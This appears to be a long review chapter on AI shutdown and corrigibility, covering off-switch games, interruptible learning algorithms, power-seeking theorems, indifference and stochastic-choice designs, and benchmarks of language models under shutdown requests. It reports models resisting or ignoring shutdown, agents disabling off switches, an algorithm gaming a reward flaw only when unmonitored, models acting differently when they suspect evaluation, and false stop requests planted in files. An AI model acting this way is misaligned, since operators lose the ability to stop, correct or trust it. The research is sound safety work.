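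*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask. Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. If he confuses yes and no with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, and he should book without asking once e is above about 1.2 percent. He should also book without asking if answering makes Alice worse off by more than 0.5.

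This is a problem for any agent that gets to know its user well. It asks often at first because it is uncertain, but it has less reason to ask as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human in their model is the only source of information about U. An agent with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as dependent on where the agent can get information and how well it judges its own uncertainty.

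Designers can't solve this by making the agent permanently uncertain. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the agent's uncertainty in a simulation, the human did best when that uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Researchers have disagreed about whether an agent's declining deference to humans is a fault. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts Smitha Milli and colleagues, who saw it as a feature, with Ryan Carey, who saw it as a bug. Milli's group showed that if a human sometimes gives bad orders, an agent with a good model of what she wants can serve her better than one that always obeys. This is correct when the agent's model is good, but an off switch is mainly for cases when the model is poor.

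### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may then do better by sometimes acting without deferring to the human, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In the main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works properly on just one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and stopping is worth zero.

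| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. On average, the agent and the human get 1.

They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, an average gain of 1. When the agent asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. Overall they get 1.75, which is the most they can achieve without talking. The human can no longer stop legacy code on version 2.0, but it does little harm there.

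If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in all four cases, and they would get 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that the agent can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Partial improvements in what the human can see or the agent can tell her have less predictable effects. In a second version of the example, when the human could see only the first digit of her version number, the best agent always asked. When she could see the whole number, the best agent stopped asking about one of the two kinds of code. Allowing the agent a few more messages can also make it defer less.

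Under the best joint strategy, better information and more communication never reduced the payoff, even when the agent asked less often. But the payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, as Garber and colleagues note, so asking less often could still be a problem. A developer who improves an operator's dashboard should therefore check whether the agent still asks.

### An agent that is confidently wrong

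A more serious objection concerns agents with a mistaken model of what humans value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this objection in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a wider family of models that includes the off-switch game. In CIRL, an agent infers a human's goals from her behaviour.

In Carey's game, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One agent in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. This agent is still uncertain and still learns from what the human tells it, but it prefers the risky action in either case, so no instruction from her can change its choice.

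In 5 percent of games, the agent is faulty and the action is truly harmful. The human loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since no game can gain her more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does. Letting her give a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too. Its distribution for U has no negative values, so E[max(U, 0)] equals E[U], and the agent calculates that the abort option is worth nothing even when the action is truly harmful.

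Carey then supposed that designers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown instruction. The human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path instead. She gets 1 from each sound agent and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This works only if the agent can't avoid the point at which she gives the order, because a faulty agent would avoid it if it could.

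Rewarding the agent for shutting down is not a reliable remedy. If the reward is large enough, even sound agents shut down and do no work. The reward could instead equal exactly what the agent would have expected from continuing, so that it is indifferent. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as some spare computing power.

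Milli and colleagues proposed a test for faulty models. The agent obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model would have predicted the human's orders, and defers permanently if not. This test would catch many errors, but Carey describes one it misses. Suppose the agent's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The agent predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, then carries out the bad action every time.

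The sign error in Carey's example is an extreme case, and we can't infer from it how often real agents would have such faults. But an off switch is a last resort for when other precautions have failed, so it should not depend on the agent having the right values. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove it.

Carey and Everitt later proved, in *Human Control* (2023), that a CIRL agent without such a module shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: it can work out the hidden facts on which the human's values depend, its shutdown always takes effect, the human never asks for a shutdown needlessly, and the agent knows everything she has observed. The agent in the file-deletion game fails the last condition because it can't see which version the human is running.

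### A goal the agent must already have

The off-switch game also assumes much of what a worried developer would like to achieve, because its agent already aims to do what the human wants and only has to learn what that is. An agent trained on a fixed reward has no such uncertainty, so it treats a stop as an interruption rather than as information about its goal. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the game's decision rule. The result is therefore best read as a specification for an agent someone might build, and is weak evidence about how existing agents behave.

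Even an agent with the right goal might avoid learning. The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that a developer might reasonably want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent can prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation for most realistic problems, and an agent that knows it may update badly can have a reason to avoid information.

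Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reply that approximate updating is much better than none. In 1,000 simulations, they gave an agent 30 noisy comparisons to learn a human's preferences from. An agent that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Agents that used any of three approximate measures of uncertainty sometimes deferred, and all three kinds made similar decisions. This is a good practical answer, but it doesn't restore the guarantee Neth questioned.

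The second proposal concerns how agents learn what people want. Suppose an engineer cares about both speed and reliability, and one migration plan is faster while the other is more reliable. She may be unable to rank them. If a training form forces her to pick one anyway, she may choose the faster plan on Monday and the more reliable one on Tuesday. An agent that assumes she has a single scale of values will take this for carelessness, and if it is also certain of its estimate of her preferences, it will never defer to her. Companies usually force such choices when they collect comparisons to train language models.

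Benavoli and colleagues allow the human to answer that the two plans are incomparable. Economists call such preferences incomplete. They prove that if she is otherwise rational, no other choice dominates deferring, which means none is better by all of her standards. Deferring is therefore acceptable, but acting alone may be too, so this result is weaker than the original.

Their third proposal stops the agent from trading off shutdown against task rewards. It responds to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. His *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their shutdown button being pressed, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses to do so. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each task is worth up to 10. An agent that could complete eleven tasks worth 10 each by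 disobeying would gain 110, so it would disobey. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the agent obey, but the agent could no longer compare tasks, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest scoring each of the agent's options twice, once for obeying the human's instruction and once for the task. The agent compares the first scores and uses the second only to break ties, so no amount of task value can outweigh an instruction to stop. Mathematicians call such utilities non-Archimedean. The first score depends on what the human has said, so the agent gains nothing by shutting down when she wants it to continue.

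This would deal with Carey's sign error if the error affected only the second score. As in his separate module, the stop no longer depends on the agent's estimate of U. But the agent will also obey a mistaken order, and will stop halfway through a migration if told to, however bad the abort payoff. Benavoli and colleagues accept that operators must make sure the system can reach a safe state, as a pilot does when someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot.

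*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a way to narrow the rule by requiring obedience only in specified circumstances. A designer could then exclude the case of the toddler in the car. But someone would have to define those circumstances in advance, and the agent would have to recognise them correctly.

Strict priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries a small risk. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear. But an agent that gave strict priority to obeying orders to stop might refuse to migrate anything if heavy network traffic from a migration made it slightly more likely to miss a later order.

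They have not yet shown how to build such an agent. Learning the two scores from human comparisons could fail if the data contained too few examples of shutdown instructions, so they suggest building in the first score by hand. Their model also covers only a single decision, made after the human has given her instruction, so it leaves out an agent that acts earlier to make the instruction less likely. Thornley's result about patience concerns that earlier behaviour. They agree with Garber and colleagues that an agent and a human with different beliefs may reach different decisions even when they want the same thing, but leave that problem to future work.

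## How training shapes the response to being stopped

For an agent with a fixed reward, being stopped only means that the rewards end. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it learns nothing about its goal from being stopped.

### A stop as lost reward

Suppose an agent that processes a company's orders has three possible states: working with its off switch connected, working with the switch disconnected, and stopped. Each step of work earns 1, a stopped agent earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. While the switch is connected, an operator stops the agent after each step with probability 0.1. The two working states are then worth

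Connected: V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 5.26

Disconnected: V = 1 + 0.9 × V, so V = 10

Measured by the agent's reward, the operator's abort option is worth 5.26 − 10 = −4.74. The value is negative because the operator holds the option but the agent loses the return. If disconnecting the switch takes one step without reward, during which the operator might still stop the agent, disconnecting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. This is more than 5.26, so an agent that maximises return disconnects the switch. It would do so even if disconnecting took three such steps (5.31), but not four (4.30).

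Now suppose that the operator stops the agent only when a fault appears, and that each fault would cost the company 30 if the work continued. The company also gets 5.26 with the switch, but −17 without it. The abort option is therefore worth about 22 to the company and about −5 to the agent, entirely because the reward omits the loss from faults. If the designers included that loss, the agent would leave the switch alone, but they would have to foresee the fault.

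Nothing in this example gives the agent a wish to survive. It would disconnect the switch just to process more orders.

### What different algorithms learn from being stopped

The agent in the example already knows how often the operator will stop it. A real learner has to find this out from experience, and some algorithms never do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with another one, as when an operator takes over a robot's controls. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if it doesn't learn from such interruptions to prevent them or to seek them. It proves that Q-learning, a common algorithm, already has this property and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to gain it.

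Both algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action actually taken there. Suppose a robot reaches a spot in a corridor where an operator freezes it half the time. Walking on from there is worth 10 and standing still is worth 4. Q-learning values the spot at 10, the value of the best action, while Sarsa values it at the average, 7. If a detour around the operator is worth 8, the robot trained with Sarsa takes the detour and the one trained with Q-learning doesn't.

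Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to all cases where the action taken differs from the one the agent chose. They pointed out that Sarsa has two versions in these cases. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, even if an operator imposed it. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as if nobody had intervened. They compared both versions with Q-learning and with evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that score highest.

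In one test, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random.

| Algorithm | Type | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
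| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | No |

An on-policy algorithm evaluates the policy the agent is following, and an off-policy algorithm evaluates a different one. Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original versions of these tests, had suggested that this distinction explained why Sarsa adapts to interruptions and Q-learning doesn't. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but ignores interruptions. Whether an algorithm adapts depends on whether its target includes what the operator did.

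None of the four algorithms behaved well in both tests. Whisky changes the agent's later actions just as an operator does, so a learner that ignores one of these influences also ignores the other. A developer who chooses Q-learning to keep the off switch safe therefore also gets an agent that will not learn to protect itself from damage.

The high scorers did less well on a third test. The agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and could earn an extra point either way by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before any real attempt, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw.

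- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw, and lost 3 points each time the supervisor caught them.
- Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation, where nobody aborted anything, and earned 1.
- Evolution strategies behaved properly in simulation, exploited the flaw for real, and earned 3.

Honest work would have scored 2. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are the most desirable, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

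These results depend on how the designer represents a stop. Q-learning is unaffected when an operator replaces the agent's action, but it does take account of changes in the world. In the order-processing example, a stop sends the agent to a new state that it can never leave, so an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning would arrive at 5.26 and disconnect the switch.

The same choice comes up whenever a person cuts a training episode short. If the learner treats the cut as an ending worth zero, it learns that stops are bad. If it instead uses its own estimate of what the next state would have been worth, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for artificial time limits, both working states have a value of 10 and disconnecting the switch only wastes a step. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, similarly describes safe interruptibility as having the algorithm update after an interruption as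 if the agent had received the reward it expected.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store a separate value for every action in every state and keep trying all of them. An operator who always stops the agent at the same place violates the second condition, because the agent never learns what happens past that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement *New paper* (2016) reports a broader result for ideal agents in deterministic environments, but nobody could compute such an agent. Language models raise a different problem because their training text describes off switches, so a model may have learned what they do without ever having been stopped.

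### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is across all possible reward functions. Suppose one action leads to one set of lasting outcomes, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the first set into part of the second. They proved that, for an agent that cares enough about the distant future, the second action is optimal for most reward functions.

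"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least half of the ways to shuffle its values among the states make the second action optimal. Shutdown is a single outcome that the agent can never leave, so it is usually the smaller set. If shutdown is one of ten lasting outcomes the agent could end up in, it is the best one for only about one shuffled function in ten.

An agent that keeps its options open can be useful to the company. For example, it might keep the old database, which also lets the company reverse the migration. But the theorem counts only outcomes that the agent can reach through its own actions. An agent that has disconnected its operator can still finish, pause, reverse or abandon the migration, so it keeps its self-held abort while the company loses the outside-held abort. The agent also gains options, because the operator can no longer confine it to a single outcome.

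The obvious objection is that developers do not pick rewards at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by considering only reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Many such functions agree on every situation the agent has seen but differ on new ones. Suppose that in a new situation shutting down brings a single reward of 5, while another state brings 0.3 at every step, worth 3 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down brings 0.3 while the other state brings 5 at every step, worth 50 in total, so the agent carries on. Every reward function that favours shutdown has at least one counterpart like this that favours carrying on, and more if there are more states the agent can keep returning to.

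In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that the twins are not equally likely. He imagines an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes but has never seen an unattended albino snake. Countless reward functions fit its training and favour taking the snake, but the agent will very probably leave it alone because it has learned what theft is. Similarly, an agent that has learned to respect requests may respect a shutdown request in a situation it has never met.

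This seems right as far as it goes, so nobody should read "nine in ten" as the probability that a trained agent resists. Thorstad accepts, however, that developers might have reason to worry if ordinary training includes few shutdown requests, since an agent would then have few examples to generalise from. A second reply comes from a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, which extends the result to decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that somebody could redirect them towards many different goals.

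Another, simpler reply is that a designer chose the order-processing agent's reward for a sensible reason rather than at random, and it still gave the agent an incentive to disconnect the switch. A developer who knows the reward should therefore work out which behaviour it encourages, because that is more informative than any theorem about most rewards.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Most proposed remedies try to remove the incentive without making the agent less useful. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. One is the correction in Carey's example, usually called utility indifference, which makes shutting down worth as much to the agent as continuing.

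In the order-processing example, the correction gives the agent a reward of 10 whenever the operator stops it. Working with the switch connected is then worth 10, while disconnecting it first is worth 9, so the agent leaves the switch connected.

The reward for being stopped has to roughly match what continuing is worth to the agent. If the reward is 5, the agent disconnects the switch, because disconnecting it is worth 8.6 and working with it connected is worth only 7.6. If the reward is 15, the agent does better to spend a step getting itself stopped (13.5) than to keep working (12.4). The designer therefore needs a good estimate of the value of continuing at every moment, which is hard to get for an agent that does complicated work. Even a perfectly chosen reward gives the agent no reason to repair a broken switch, and Carey found that a trivial side benefit may be enough to make it avoid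 a stop.

Cullen and colleagues also mention proposals to give the agent the goal of shutting itself down, or a goal that expires after a set time. They say only three approaches have any experimental support, including safely interruptible algorithms and the one they test.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

That approach comes from Thornley, whose theorem about shutdown assumed that the agent can rank any two outcomes. He instead proposes an agent that has preferences between runs with the same number of steps, but none between runs of different lengths. In behavioural terms, this means that when the agent is offered a short run and a long one, it chooses at random, then does as well as it can in a run of that length.

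Thornley argues that such an agent, if it meets some further conditions, will act in an uncertain world as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. Suppose the order-processing agent considers disconnecting its switch, and every run length remains possible whether or not it does. If it runs for five steps, it processes five orders by working throughout and four by disconnecting the switch first. If it runs for fifty, it processes fifty or forty-nine. Disconnecting the switch loses one order at every length, so the agent doesn't do it.

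To train this, designers put the agent through the same small grid many times. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays the end of the run. Its reward for a coin in run i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. λ is a constant below 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two runs. In the third run, choosing the long one again earns 0.9 times the normal reward, and choosing the short one earns 1.11 times. The agent gets more reward by varying the length, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so it has to randomise rather than alternate.

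*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple agents could learn this behaviour in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality, which is 1 when the agent chooses between two lengths with equal probability, and usefulness, the share of available coins it collects given the length it chose. Agents trained with one algorithm scored 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness, and those trained with another scored 0.77 and 0.75. Their usefulness was 11 and 18 percent higher, respectively, than that of agents with an ordinary reward, possibly because the randomness kept them from memorising the training grids. An agent with a neutrality of 0.75 still chooses one length about 79 percent of the time, which is some way from indifference.

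A language model trained on written descriptions of such grids did better, scoring 0.96 on neutrality and a perfect score on usefulness. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a fuller account of the same experiments, adds a test in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large reductions, but the trained models still interfered about a quarter of the time in a test much simpler than real work.

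The usefulness score also leaves out a loss. In one of the grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time and a coin worth 4 only if it presses the button. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average, yet still gets the maximum usefulness score. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax and notes that the loss has no upper limit.

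If Thornley's argument holds, the loss should be smaller outside the grids, because in most real tasks no action fixes the length of the run, so the agent has no reason to choose at random. But an agent that acts as if it could not affect its own shutdown won't guard against accidental shutdowns either. It might let its rented server expire halfway through a migration unless its operators renew it.

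### An agent that counts the human's options

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an agent that preserves other people's options, rather than its own as in Turner's theorem. The agent has no goal of its own in the usual sense and tries to increase what humans can achieve, whatever they want.

For each goal a person might have, the agent estimates C, the discounted probability that she attains it. Her power, in bits, is

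I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours goals she can reach reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. One with four goals, each of which she would attain half the time, has none. The agent then combines these figures across people and over time, giving extra weight to those with the least power.

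A person might want to be able to pause the agent, so that ability counts as an advantage for her. Heitzig and Potham analysed a case in which the agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the agent and one that destroys it. For most settings of their model, the agent keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destroying the agent would permanently end its help.

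However, the agent also disables the pause button if it expects people to use it too often or to lose too much of their power during a pause. An agent that people depend on heavily is therefore more likely to refuse a pause, and an unsafe agent could do a lot of damage in those cases. The agent would also resist a developer who wanted to withdraw it permanently. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it might manipulate what people believe about one another if that increased people's overall power. The work is entirely theoretical so far, and it assumes that the agent has an accurate model of how people behave.

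If people give a wrong order 10 percent of the time, the agent should ask for confirmation once before it does something irreversible. This smaller result is attractive because it would give the company an abort point in the same place as in the earlier calculations.

### How often language models comply

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. When given no instruction about how to respond, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told to put shutdown above everything else.

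In October, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, described in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted one of six shutdown requests at a random point, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or keep working, and everything except stopping counted as non-compliance. It could also check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. Seven models each faced 9,000 of these tests.

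Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 percent of requests on programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 percent on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. On the command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues also tried unsigned requests and false ones planted in files the agent read while working.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
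|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the false ones, so anyone who could insert a sentence into a file could trigger the company's abort option. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify but none of those it could, so signing requests seems to solve the problem for that model. An operator who measured only compliance with unsigned requests would have ranked Gemini well above Fable 5.

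The wording of the stop message also affected compliance. In the developer sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7 percent of plain requests to stop, but with only 0.3 percent of messages saying that the team had cancelled the task. Qwen's failure rate for plain requests was 18.2 percent. An order to terminate, combined with a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget, sometimes had the opposite effect. Kimi responded to one by hurrying to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

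Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model does after it receives a request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, estimated an average probability of 95 to 98 percent that transcripts of the benchmark tasks came from an evaluation, compared with 79 percent for the developer sessions.

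### Self-preservation or task focus?

Schlatter's results might mean that some models want to keep running. They might also mean that the models prioritized the task, since the users had asked for answers to the problems and never told the models to allow the shutdown.

A team at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown go ahead, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that, so this is fairly strong evidence for task focus in the models they tested. Task focus doesn't fully explain the behavior of Grok 4, which still resisted in 67 percent of runs after Schlatter and colleagues clarified that it should allow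 a shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task.

The reasons models gave in the newer test support the same conclusion. On the command-line tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39 percent of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22 percent. On the SWE-bench tasks, they said the work was nearly finished in 14 percent of non-compliant responses, and non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a recording to 1.2 percent near the end. Stated reasons can be wrong, though, and models gave no reason in more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench.

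Some models also continued after verifying that the signature was genuine. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of non-compliant responses came after a successful check, so doubt about the sender cannot explain that 61 percent.

An operator would need a different remedy for each explanation. Clear instructions and signed requests should help if the model is focused on its task, but if it wants to survive, they might only teach it to resist more carefully. Task focus can also cause harm, as the order-processing agent showed. These experiments gave the models their goals in the prompt, so they reveal little about a model that picked up a harmful goal in training.

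### Being willing to stop and being good at it

An agent can accept an interruption and still handle it badly. It might stop at once and leave half the customer records in each database, or accept a correction but carry on with the old plan. In the developer sessions, 18.5 percent of the responses that Biyani and colleagues counted as non-compliant were procedural errors by models that agreed to stop but then picked the action for postponing.

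*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how competently agents handle interruptions, using InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a map service. A user interrupts the agent 60 percent of the way through each task to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. The user never asks the agent to stop, so it has no reason to resist.

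After a user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44 percent, and Mistral Large 3 about 23 percent. Most successes came within the first ten of those actions. In one failure, a user who wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university changed the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey.

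These figures don't isolate the effect of the interruption, because the comparison runs never received the new information and no run had it from the start. Some of the failures may be due to tasks the models couldn't have done anyway. The finding that success usually rises with more interruptions has a similar limitation, since each interruption supplied information the agent needed. In an exception to that pattern, DeepSeek V3.1's success rate rose from 12 to 21 percent with a second update but fell slightly with a third, even though the third also contained necessary information.

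Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a study first released in 2025, interrupted models while they were still reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. It mainly covers open-weight models, because companies that rent out their models don't let outsiders intervene at that stage. There were three kinds of interruption, and each had its own typical failure:

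- When the researchers cut off the reasoning and demanded an answer, models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times longer than usual.
- When they asked for a faster answer, some models gave up reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 percent.
- When they corrected the problem itself, some models doubted the correction and solved the original version. Late corrections lowered performance by up to 60 percent.

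The first failure concerns exercise reliability, because the operator pays for computing that the stop was supposed to end. The third resembles the doubts about unsigned shutdown requests, and a similar remedy helped. Adding a sentence in the model's voice, saying that it had verified the update, restored full accuracy on the easier mathematics problems but not on the hardest ones or on programming.

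Forced answers were generally more accurate the longer the model had been reasoning. A database migration is different, because stopping in the middle of a switch can be worse than stopping before or after it. None of these tests measures the state an agent leaves behind when it stops. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands on the benchmark tasks, and Zou and colleagues never asked for a halt.

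Training an agent to accept being stopped may make it worse at stopping safely. A Q-learning agent that ignores interruptions does not interfere with its off switch, but it also has no reason to save its work before a likely stop. Thornley's design could in principle avoid this conflict. Among runs that end after forty steps, his agent can still prefer the one that leaves the database in working order, so it has a reason to prepare for a stop but not to prevent one. The coin-collecting grids cannot test whether agents would learn to do this, because stopping there leaves nothing half-finished.

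## Deploy, pilot or wait: the developer's choice

A company that deploys an AI model may later have to stop the deployment, which would be an outside-held abort. The company can make stopping easier by starting with a small pilot or by waiting until it knows more, but both delay the benefits.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares these choices over two periods. A firm can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. In the next period it sees how much AI has improved, and if it has not yet deployed, it can then do so or give up. The three choices are worth:

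Deploy: km − I + γ(k + d)[m + ρ(E[M] − m)]

Pilot: −p + γE[max{(k + ℓ)M − I, 0}]

Wait: γE[max{kM − I, 0}]

Here m is the quality of AI today and M is its quality in the next period. The firm's own capability, k, includes its data and its staff's skill at checking results. A period of use earns the firm its capability times the AI's quality. Full deployment costs I, which the firm can't recover, and raises its capability by d. A pilot costs p and raises capability by ℓ, but earns nothing in the meantime. The discount factor is γ. The system's modularity, ρ, is the share of AI's improvement that a system installed today can absorb without further spending.

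Tewari has in mind firms that install AI from outside suppliers. A developer that builds a product around its own model is in much the same position, because it knows a better model will follow.

In his main example, k is 0.8, m is 1, deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12 and γ is 0.95. The firm expects the quality of AI to rise from 1 to 1.8. If its system can absorb only 20 percent of the improvement, deploying now is worth

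0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2) × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.098

Waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot is worth 0.117, so the firm should run the pilot. If the system can absorb 80 percent of the improvement, deploying is worth 0.358, so the firm should deploy immediately.

The pilot does well here partly because Tewari assumes that it raises capability by 0.4, twice as much as full deployment does. If it raised capability by only 0.2, its value under his formula would be about −0.045, and waiting would be better. He describes the figures as illustrations, not estimates. His disclosure about Omega Venture Partners, the AI investment firm he works for, applies to this paper too.

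### Why uncertainty helps those who have not committed

The effect of uncertainty is easiest to see if next period's AI has only two possible values, each equally likely. The other figures are the same as before.

| Quality of AI next period | Deploy, absorbing 20% | Deploy, absorbing 80% | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 for certain | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 1.4 or 2.2 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.184 | 0 |
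| 1.0 or 2.6 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.412 | 0.038 |

Only the average outcome matters to a firm that has already deployed, because it gains as much from good news as it loses from bad news. A firm that has run a pilot deploys after good news and gives up after bad news, so it benefits from a wider spread of outcomes, like the mine owner with the right to close. In the last row, the pilot is worth more than even the highly modular deployment.

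In this model, uncertainty slows full commitment to a new technology, but it can also lead a firm that would otherwise have done nothing to run a pilot. A pilot is better than waiting only if the expected gain from what the firm learns exceeds the cost. In Tewari's main example, the gain is about 0.22 and the cost is 0.12.

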